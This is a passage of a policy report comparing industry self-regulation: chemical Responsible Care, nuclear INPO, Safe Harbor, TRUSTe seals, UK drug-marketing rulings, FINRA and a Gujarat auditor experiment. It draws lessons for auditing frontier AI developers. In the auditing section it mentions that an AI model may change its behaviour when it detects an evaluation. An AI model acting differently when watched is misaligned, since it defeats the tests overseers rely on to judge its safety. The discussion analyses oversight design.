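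The chemical distributors' association already required outside verification and had ended the membership of companies that refused it, though it wouldn't name them. Its inspectors checked only that procedures existed, and a group of manufacturers that included Dow and ExxonMobil argued that this was not enough. The group negotiated an extra inspection that described how a distributor actually unloaded its trucks, and manufacturers could read the report before signing a contract. The manufacturers' own association also verified only that its members had procedures, but it offered the public no such extra inspection.

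### How a pollution law made the programme testable

To judge Responsible Care, researchers needed more than a list of members and a combined result. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal rules require from chemical plants, whether or not the plants' owners belong to an association. The Environmental Protection Agency has collected these reports since 1987 in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant with at least ten full-time employees must report if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds.

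King and Lenox used the inventory to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these plants, of which 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Some chemicals are far more harmful than others, so the researchers weighted each one by the size of spill that would require an emergency response:

toxicity-weighted emissions = sum, over all chemicals, of (pounds emitted ÷ pounds that trigger a response)

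The trigger is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emitted 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's score from its size and its branch of the industry. If the predicted score were 8, this plant would count as dirtier than its peers.

King and Lenox found that members were dirtier than their peers to begin with and improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler of two comparisons, members improved more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times. But the second comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction. It is safer to conclude that membership brought no visible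 benefit than that it did harm.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same ten years. An association that published only this total could have presented it as proof that its programme worked. Plant-level figures showed that non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. Non-members may have sped up because the programme drew critics' attention to them.

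The inventory also has weaknesses. Companies file their own reports, and members may have appeared to pollute more because they reported more carefully. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, also criticise the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

### Who joined, and whether joining helped

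The dirtier companies may have joined for protection. A member accused of negligence could point out that it followed the industry's accepted practices, and it ran little risk of expulsion. Lenox and Nash (2003) looked for the same pattern in four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that dirtier companies tended to join at least one programme and cleaner companies another. The programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members.

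This fits the theory of adverse selection, but four programmes are too few to establish that expulsions caused the difference. The programmes also had different purposes. Nash reports that textile companies joined theirs partly to please customers such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own. A dirty company would have had less to gain from joining if those customers examined it closely.

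If dirtier companies are more likely to join, researchers can't simply compare members with non-members. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then takes Dow less extra work, because it has to do some of that work anyway. If Dow joins, its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change emissions in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership.

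Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel between three and four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, they found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee, and only in some of their tests. Neither version found that members reduced pollution on average.

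The same two economists reached a more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants belonging to members, a fall of 69%. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the effect shrank from 2.99 accidents to 0.66. The larger figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly lenient test, according to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*. It also relies on an estimate that members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 each year without the programme, while non-members'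 plants had 1.1, so members' plants would have to have been far more dangerous than everyone else's without it.

Both results could still be true. Preventing accidents saves companies money on insurance and legal claims, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that much of this prevention can be done cheaply if senior managers pay attention. Chief executives have a reason to pay attention if they must sign a yearly report and meet critical peers at industry events. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and the law didn't limit some of the chemicals in the inventory. A code without penalties may therefore work best where companies already have something to gain.

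Plants owned by Responsible Care members had 1.6 accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.1 at other plants. Membership would therefore have misled neighbours who took it as a sign that a plant was safer than others, even if members' plants would have had more accidents without the programme.

### The change to outside certification

Responsible Care began to require outside certification in the early 2000s. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders answered the research by noting that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised the programme's compulsory audits and contrasted its public reporting with weaker efforts in other industries.

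According to the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report to say that his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. If so, some of the pressure to reform came from outsiders using data that the association did not control.

It is harder to establish whether certification improved members' performance, because the studies of pollution and accidents above use data from 2001 or earlier, before the change. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn specifically against relying on programmes without outside certification, but this doesn't mean certified programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that economists also disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general. Certification might improve a company's procedures without revealing anything about its emissions, which neighbours can look up in the inventory.

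### The nuclear industry's private grades

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led American utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its directors are senior industry executives, and each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, according to the oil spill commission. A team of about 20 people studied data from the site for two weeks, spent another two weeks there, and then took a week or two to write and review its report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility under inspection. The team watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and reviewed maintenance and training.

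INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Other companies might then offer to lend the utility staff.

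People in that room received level 4 disclosure, while the public received level 0. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites that had earned a 1, the top grade. Guests could work out which sites had missed it, but not whether a particular site had earned a 2 or a 4.

A low grade also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to sites with better grades, which it could read at INPO's office but not copy. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, or risk losing its cover. Damson's threat to resign from an AI association would carry much less weight if leaving meant losing its insurance.

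INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. The two organisations met four times a year, and INPO told the agency about serious problems at specific plants. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported repeated safety failures at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep at work. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, and INPO's concerns prompted the agency to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

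### Whether secrecy made inspections more honest

There is a reasonable case for keeping peer reviews confidential. Inspectors depend on employees being willing to describe mistakes, including their own. If a newspaper or an opposing lawyer could read the report, employees might say less and managers might ask a lawyer to check every answer. An inspector on loan from another plant might also hesitate to give a damaging grade to a utility whose staff could later inspect that plant.

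INPO had shared its reports with the regulator since 1982, as Judge Edwards recounts in an appeal ruling. In 1984 the regulator refused to release them to a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, which sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether publication would make future reports less useful to the regulator.

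An appeals court settled the matter more broadly two years later, ruling that the government could withhold any commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The Department of Justice notes that an older test still applied to information that companies had to submit. A voluntary arrangement could therefore be more secret than a compulsory one. AI developers that volunteer test results to an American agency might make a similar argument for keeping them private.

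The need for honesty is a good reason to withhold employees' comments, but a weaker reason to withhold a site's grade. INPO already removed the site's name when it shared lessons with the rest of the industry, and it could have published each site's grade without the details behind it. Publishing grades might still have made inspectors more lenient, but the private system gives no way to measure how much.

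### How good the evidence for INPO is

INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO in 1994, considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, according to King and Lenox.

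However, these figures compare the industry before and after INPO, with no group of utilities outside it. Government inspectors, insurers and INPO were all visiting the same plants, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is a common problem with programmes that nearly every company joins at the same time. Responsible Care would also look like a success on this kind of evidence, because the chemical industry's emissions fell by nearly half while it was running.

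INPO probably did help. It could change what utilities did, as Peach Bottom shows, and during its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. The oil spill commission concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped". The commission also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigour and questioned whether it could be impartial when the industry paid for it.

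The public couldn't judge whether that criticism was right without the grades or the reports. If 10–15% of sites had a grade of 3 or 4, the industry itself ranked seven to ten plants well below the best, and people living nearby couldn't find out which ones.

### What AI developers have in common with each industry

The two programmes differed in how easily anyone could measure failure and in what a failing member stood to lose. AI developers resemble the nuclear industry in some respects and the chemical industry in others.

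| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of failure | Toxic emissions, though the codes set no target | Automatic shutdowns, radiation exposure and others | Mostly missing |
| Shared fate after one accident | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Strong for new laws, weaker for customers |
| Sanction that costs money | None in practice | Higher premiums and possible loss of insurance | Fines under EU law; none under the American codes |
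| Regulator with access | Received emissions data but had no part in the codes | Heard about serious problems and could close a plant | The EU's AI Office; no equivalent under the White House accord |

An automatic shutdown means much the same thing at any reactor, whereas AI developers choose their own tests and definitions. They could start by counting something simple, such as how often a model gets into another organisation's systems during testing. This count would penalise the companies that look hardest for such cases unless outside inspectors examined every developer in a similar way, as INPO's inspectors do with nuclear sites.

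Shared fate gives AI developers a reason to cooperate, but it didn't make chemical companies cut pollution faster. It worked better for nuclear utilities, which also answered to an insurer and a regulator. AI developers have no comparable industry insurer, but governments could create a financial incentive in other ways. Lenox suggests giving companies in effective programmes preferential treatment in public contracts.

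The oil spill commission warns against doing without a regulator and gives two examples. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities wrote a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash after opposing regulation. In 2008 a dam failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The White House accord also has no regulator, unlike the EU code.

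AI developers also compete much more than nuclear utilities did. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so a utility could lend staff to another without helping a rival take its customers. When the commission asked whether the oil industry could copy INPO, the head of the offshore drilling regulator warned that companies might not want competitors to see their technology during inspections. The same objection applies to AI companies' staff inspecting each other's companies, though using independent inspectors could avoid it.

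The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage, since six chief executives can question each other more easily than 191 can, but it may not last. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO representative Jeff Place acknowledged that INPO has had little contact with some of the companies now designing new reactors, especially very small ones. An accident at one of those companies could hurt every other company in the industry.

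## Privacy seals, drug-marketing rulings and broker records

The chemical and nuclear programmes kept members' results private, but some other industries publish information about each company. American companies could join a public list or display a seal to show that they protected people's privacy, but neither was a reliable sign that they did. Britain's drug industry and America's brokerage industry go further and name those that break the rules. Outsiders can learn much more from these records, although many offenders broke the rules again.

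### Safe Harbor and its public list

A European law that took effect in 1998 restricted the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection, including the United States. Under the Safe Harbor agreement, which the EU accepted in 2000, American companies could receive the data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles.

A company joined by certifying itself to the US Department of Commerce, which added it to a public list. On the form, the company stated which kinds of data its certification covered and which independent body would settle complaints. It also had to have a privacy policy and renew its certification every year. World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* found no evidence that the department had audited or seriously reviewed the programme since it began.

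The Safe Harbor principles, which Wilson Sonsini quotes, required that authorities be able to act against a company that broke its promises, for example under the law against unfair and deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that law, but it needed a public promise to compare with the company's conduct. The FTC might therefore have had no case against a company that broke the Safe Harbor rules by publishing no privacy policy.

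*The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), a study for the consultancy Galexia, examined all 1,597 entries on the list. It checked them only against the principle on enforcement and dispute resolution, and just 348 passed. The table counts each failed entry once, under the first problem that ruled it out.

| Problem | Entries removed |
|---|---|
| Duplicate or test entry, or a company that collected no European data | 26 |
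| Membership had lapsed | 462 |
| Privacy policy unreachable, or available only with a password or on request | 208 |
| Policy did not mention Safe Harbor | 127 |
| Policy did not explain who would settle complaints | 279 |
| Complaints went to an expensive arbitrator | 107 |
| Company cited a complaints or privacy scheme that had closed or that it didn't belong to | 34 |
| Misleading seal or claim of official certification | 6 |

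One of the expensive arbitrators charged at least $120 an hour, with a four-hour minimum, plus an administration fee, which few people would pay to complain about a misused email address.

Many of the 1,597 entries were out of date, so a fairer base is the 1,109 current members, of which 348, or 31%, passed. Connolly also failed 151 companies because people needed a password or had to contact the company to read its policy. Even if all 151 had otherwise complied, the share would have been only 45%. A company that passed might still have broken any of the other six principles.

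Connolly also found 206 companies whose websites falsely claimed membership. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date. Third-party seals didn't solve the problem, because 26 companies with a Safe Harbor seal from the privacy company TRUSTe were missing from the current membership list. Another 24 organisations claimed that the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified them, although members certified themselves.

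Publicity alone did little to change this. EU reviews in 2002 and 2004 had criticised missing or inadequate privacy policies, but Connolly saw little improvement by 2008. He also found no sign that American authorities had acted against the false claims.

The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases the following year, against companies that had let their membership lapse but still claimed to belong. It later accused Google, Facebook and MySpace of breaking privacy promises, and in January 2014 it announced settlements with 12 more companies over lapsed memberships. Galexia (2013) reported some improvement in compliance and enforcement, but still found a high level of false claims. The EU's highest court struck down the agreement in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance.

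Most of the FTC's cases involved false claims of membership, which anyone could detect by comparing a company's website with the membership list. Checking whether a company handles data as it promised is much harder. An AI developer that falsely claimed to have signed a code would be just as easy to catch, but one that falsely claimed to have tested its models might not be.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

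TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for seals they could display to reassure visitors. The FTC endorsed such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether websites with a seal were safer than others.

To do this, he needed a measure of safety that didn't come from TRUSTe or the websites. He used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor gave each website's sign-up form a different email address so it could trace any junk mail to the site responsible. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware.

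Among roughly half a million popular websites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of those without one. Sites with the seal were still less trustworthy when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. He made this comparison to check whether TRUSTe's customers had more complicated websites, with more ways to fail the tests.

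A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

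This fits the theory of adverse selection, but it doesn't mean that the seal made any website worse or that the 50 sites had broken TRUSTe's rules. Those rules were mostly about disclosing how a site used personal information, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety were relying on a promise that TRUSTe didn't require sites to make.

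TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's study. TRUSTe said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, since a company can rewrite its privacy policy and still send junk mail.

TRUSTe withdrew only two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a member to change anything. Companies paid for their seals, so TRUSTe lost revenue whenever it turned a company away.

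BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, had three untrustworthy sites among its 287 members (1%). Edelman attributes this to its more detailed checks, but three sites are too few to establish that its members were safer than average. When he compared only more complicated websites, BBBOnLine's members appeared slightly less trustworthy than others, though this could also be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few websites had joined.

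In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had claimed to recheck every certified company each year, but according to the FTC it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The case also covered customers' websites that still described TRUSTe as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. Connolly had publicly pointed out this error within months of the change, almost six years before the FTC acted.

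### How the UK drug industry names offenders

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) has had a code on marketing prescription drugs since 1958. In 1993 it created the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to deal with complaints about companies that break the code.

Anyone can complain to the PMCPA, where a case manager decides whether there is enough evidence to proceed. If there is, a panel of at least two other staff members rules on the case. Either side can appeal to a board that includes senior drug company executives, but independent members must be in the majority for every case. After each case, the PMCPA publishes a report naming the company, whether or not it broke the code.

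A company that broke the code must promise to stop and must pay a charge, which in 2025 was £5,000 per matter for ABPI members that accepted the ruling. In serious cases, the PMCPA also names the company in advertisements in the medical press for bringing discredit on the industry. For example, the PMCPA's *Case ruled in breach of Clause 2* (July 2026) named AGB Pharma for omitting fertility information from the prescribing information for a melatonin drug. The appeal board can order an audit or a public reprimand, and the ABPI can suspend or expel a member.

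Complaints received in 2024 led to 119 completed or nearly completed cases, and the panel found at least one breach in 69 of them (58%), according to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*. The report names the 31 companies responsible, including 12 that brought discredit on the industry. This is level 4 disclosure, but it covers only conduct that drew a complaint.

The rulings can also come late. Cases from 2024 took an average of 52 weeks, and by then many AI developers would have replaced the model in question. The PMCPA has since become faster, although its 2025 average doesn't yet include the slowest cases.

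Cost is a weaker objection to copying this system. In 2025 the PMCPA issued 161 rulings and spent £2.9 million, somewhat more than the Frontier Model Forum's revenue that year.

### Who complains, and whether companies improve

*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) compared the British system with a similar one in Sweden from 2004 to 2012.

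| | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| From other companies | 243 | 255 |
| From health professionals | 370 | 68 |
| From the industry body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Serious cases in breach | 100 | 101 |
| Average yearly charges per €100,000 of drug sales, 2009–2012 | About €5 | About €14 |

Sweden and Britain found similar numbers of breaches in different ways. Swedish companies had to send copies of their advertisements to an examiner, who started almost half of all cases. British companies had to send material only on request, and the PMCPA relied on complaints from doctors, competitors and others. Britain usually kept complainants' names confidential, which may explain why 45 complaints there came from current or former industry employees, while Sweden had none.

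Competitors can be useful informants because they know the market and lose sales to misleading advertisements. In Canada, they made 40 of 47 complaints over ten years, according to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*. But they may prefer to settle matters quietly. Companies in Britain and Sweden had to try to resolve a dispute between themselves before complaining, and the public would probably never hear about the disputes they resolved. Only five of the 119 British cases from 2024 came from another company.

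Publishing the rulings did not stop companies from offending again. Seven companies each committed more than ten serious breaches across the two countries, led by Pfizer with 19. After three Swedish rulings against it, Bayer kept making claims about how quickly its drug Levitra worked. Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest the charges were too small to deter companies, and recommend larger fines, more monitoring and more publicity.

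Breaches fell over the period, but this may be because companies advertised less. In Sweden, rulings against companies fell by 23% while the number of advertisements they submitted fell by 41%, so breaches per advertisement rose by about 30%. The researchers had no comparable country without published rulings, so they could not tell whether companies would have behaved even worse if rulings had been kept private.

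### Novo Nordisk's suspension

In March 2023 the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk, one of the world's largest drug companies, for two years. The company had sponsored LinkedIn courses that the appeal board considered disguised promotion of its weight-loss drug Saxenda (Fierce Pharma, *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group*, 2025). The complaint was made in June 2021.

The ABPI described this as the eighth such sanction in 40 years. Novo Nordisk lost its place on the association's board and its access to briefings, but it still had to follow the code and undergo further audits. Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years* reported that one of the company's senior managers was a former ABPI president, so the association was willing to sanction even a well-connected member.

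Publicity made Novo Nordisk's suspension a more severe punishment, because other organisations could respond to it. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, ended its partnership with the company because of the suspension and decided to return outstanding grants.

The ABPI restored Novo Nordisk's membership in March 2025, citing "clear, significant, and sustained improvements" (ABPI, 2025). However, the PMCPA had found in 2024 that the company had brought discredit on the industry four more times. One of these cases began when the company admitted that it had failed to disclose payments, which may be a sign that its internal checks were working better. The audits could help outsiders judge whether the company had improved, but their details are confidential.

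The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) doesn't automatically readmit members when a suspension ends. It suspended the drug company Astellas for a second year after new audits found more problems, including poor oversight and training of nurses, according to Pharmafile's *Astellas receives further year suspension from ABPI*.

The British system works partly because a company can't escape oversight by leaving. The medicines regulator has delegated much of its work on advertising to the industry but can still enforce the law itself. If a company rejects the PMCPA's authority, the PMCPA passes the complaint to the regulator.

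### FINRA and brokers' public records

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, has much more power over its members than the PMCPA has over drug companies. It can fine a firm or exclude it from the market. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that most firms need membership, so expulsion is a far greater threat than losing a seat on a trade association's board.

FINRA also runs BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker or firm. A broker's entry includes past employers, certain customer complaints and regulators' penalties. Brokers and their employers must report this information. This disclosure began in 1990, when Congress required FINRA's predecessor to set up a telephone line for questions about brokers' disciplinary records.

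The records also let researchers measure misconduct across the industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used BrokerCheck to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. At some of the largest firms, more than 15% of advisers had such a record.

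About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm where misconduct was more common. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms rely on customers who don't know how to judge an adviser. Those customers could have looked up the adviser's record on BrokerCheck, but a public record protects people only if they read it or their employer, insurer or regulator reads it for them.

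The study can't show how much misconduct BrokerCheck prevented, because BrokerCheck covers the whole industry and there is no similar group of advisers without public records to compare with. The study does show that past misconduct is a useful warning, so removing it from the record could harm customers.

Brokers can ask arbitrators to remove customer complaints from BrokerCheck. This is reasonable if a complaint is false, but customers who have settled have little reason to oppose the request. Honigsberg and Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who got a complaint removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If most of the removed complaints had been baseless, these brokers should have been no riskier than anyone else. FINRA tightened its rules in 2023, and arbitrators must now agree unanimously to remove a complaint.

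### Whether FINRA is a fair model for AI

Defenders of a FINRA for AI cite speed and expertise. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that the model may suit AI because AI changes faster than federal rules. *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference* (Selig, 2026) makes a similar case for self-regulation in finance. Selig, who chairs the federal agency that oversees derivatives markets, considers modern markets too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone.

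These are good reasons to let an industry-funded body hire specialists and test models, but they don't justify doing without a regulator. Some supporters don't propose that. Thomas (2026), for example, wants the federal government to supervise the body in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

FINRA's history supports Steele's argument against replacing public oversight with self-regulation. According to the Cato Institute, Congress expanded the Securities and Exchange Commission's powers in 1975 after gaps had emerged in the industry's self-regulation. The commission gained more power to change the industry bodies' rules and could review more of their disciplinary decisions. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such oversight.

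Even a supervised body can become too close to the industry. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations analysts warn that public members can also have conflicts of interest, which may gradually shift a board's priorities. Critics also object that such bodies have too much power and too little accountability. The Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA a year before it ran the article in favour of an AI version.

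Misconduct is also easier to define in broking than in AI. An examiner can compare a broker's trades with the customer's instructions, but the Council on Foreign Relations analysts note that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. A model can change after a test, and different tests can produce different results.

FINRA's penalties would also be hard to copy. When FINRA expels a broker or a small firm, customers still have thousands of others to choose from. A body that excluded one of the six companies in the White House accord would remove a major supplier from the market, and many businesses and government agencies might depend on its models. It could instead block a single model until the developer fixed the problem, but only if a law gave it that power.

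## Outside auditors and who sees their findings

An outside auditor can find a company's shortfall without the public learning of it. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and may control what the auditors can publish. An experiment with Indian factories found that auditors reported more truthfully under a system in which the factories no longer chose or paid them. A new Illinois law will require AI developers to publish their audits from 2028, but each developer will still choose its own auditor.

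### The steps of an audit

Suppose Damson, which tested only three of its six models before release, agrees to an outside audit. Damson chooses the auditor, so it could interview several firms and hire the one that asks the fewest questions about release dates. The two then agree on a fee, and the auditor knows it could lose next year's contract if its report is unfavorable. This arrangement could affect the report even if nobody offers a bribe.

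Damson also decides what the auditor can see. It might hand over its files on the three models it tested and say little about the others. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators of frontier models often have limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. They add that no common framework exists for describing an evaluator's access. Someone comparing audits of Damson and Alder may therefore be unable to tell which auditor saw more.

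The auditor needs a standard to judge the company against. The White House accord doesn't set one, and the December statement, as quoted by CNA, says only that the auditor will "monitor model safety". One auditor might spend the year testing models while another only reads the company's procedures.

Even an auditor who discovers the three untested models may report them only to Damson's board. The directors could then fix the problem, but customers would not know about it. If Damson has to publish a summary and can write it itself, it might say that the auditor "identified opportunities to strengthen pre-release processes". This would be true, but few readers would guess from it that Damson had released half its models untested.

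### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when industrial plants no longer choose and pay the private auditors who measure their pollution.

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which supported the research. The researchers put 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

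| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid the auditor directly | The auditor got a fixed fee from a central pool |
| Re-checks | Not part of the system | Independent agencies re-checked randomly selected reports |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually above it. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely listed far fewer plants as compliant. The new system also led plants to cut their pollution.

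This is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for the American nuclear industry, because the experiment had a comparison group. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each one helped. The fixed fee might have made little difference without the re-checks, for example. The experiment also didn't test whether publishing the reports would have improved the plants' behaviour further.

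An example shows why the changes might work best together. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $8 million from Damson over the next few years, and an honest report has a 50% chance of ending that income. The honest report would then cost the auditor $4 million on average. If re-checks caught one false report in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make honesty more profitable. If auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee, an honest report would no longer put that income at risk, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

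In January 2015 Gujarat's pollution regulator changed its rules in response to the study. Under the new rules, it assigns auditors to plants at random and has their work double-checked.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor hired by an AI developer has the same conflict of interest as one hired by a factory owner, since the client has the same power over it. A central fund would be simple to set up. The six companies in the White House accord could each pay into it, and someone else could use the money to hire the auditors.

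Random assignment would be harder because so few organisations can do the work. If there were only three qualified auditors for six developers, each auditor would repeatedly audit the same companies. An auditor might also hope to sell those companies other services, which would give it a reason to please them even if it couldn't choose its audits. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California, which has its own law on frontier AI, will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

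*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to expand the capacity for independent assessment. Accenture will contribute another $1 billion. This could ease the shortage by producing many more qualified auditors, but a developer would then have helped to pay for the organisations that assess it, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat reform ended.

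The biggest difference is that AI has no agreed equivalent of the legal pollution limit for the Gujarat plants. A second inspector there could take another reading to check whether the first was honest. Two honest AI auditors, however, could run different tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions, so a conflicting result wouldn't show that either had lied.

A re-check could also repeat the original mistake. The Korea Times article points out that Claude may change its behaviour when it detects an evaluation. If a model behaves well in both the audit and the re-check but badly in ordinary use, the two results will agree but both will be wrong.

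The Gujarat system would therefore transfer best to questions of fact. An assigned auditor could check the dates of Damson's tests and releases, and a second auditor could check the same records, without either having to decide what makes a model safe.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Each company in the accord hires its own external auditor and has no duty to publish the findings. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Force, suggested a larger role for officials in an October 2026 interview. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

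Kupor's idea, which the December commitments don't include, would make it riskier for a company to hide a bad audit, but the public might still learn nothing about the audit.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic designs its models.

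METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

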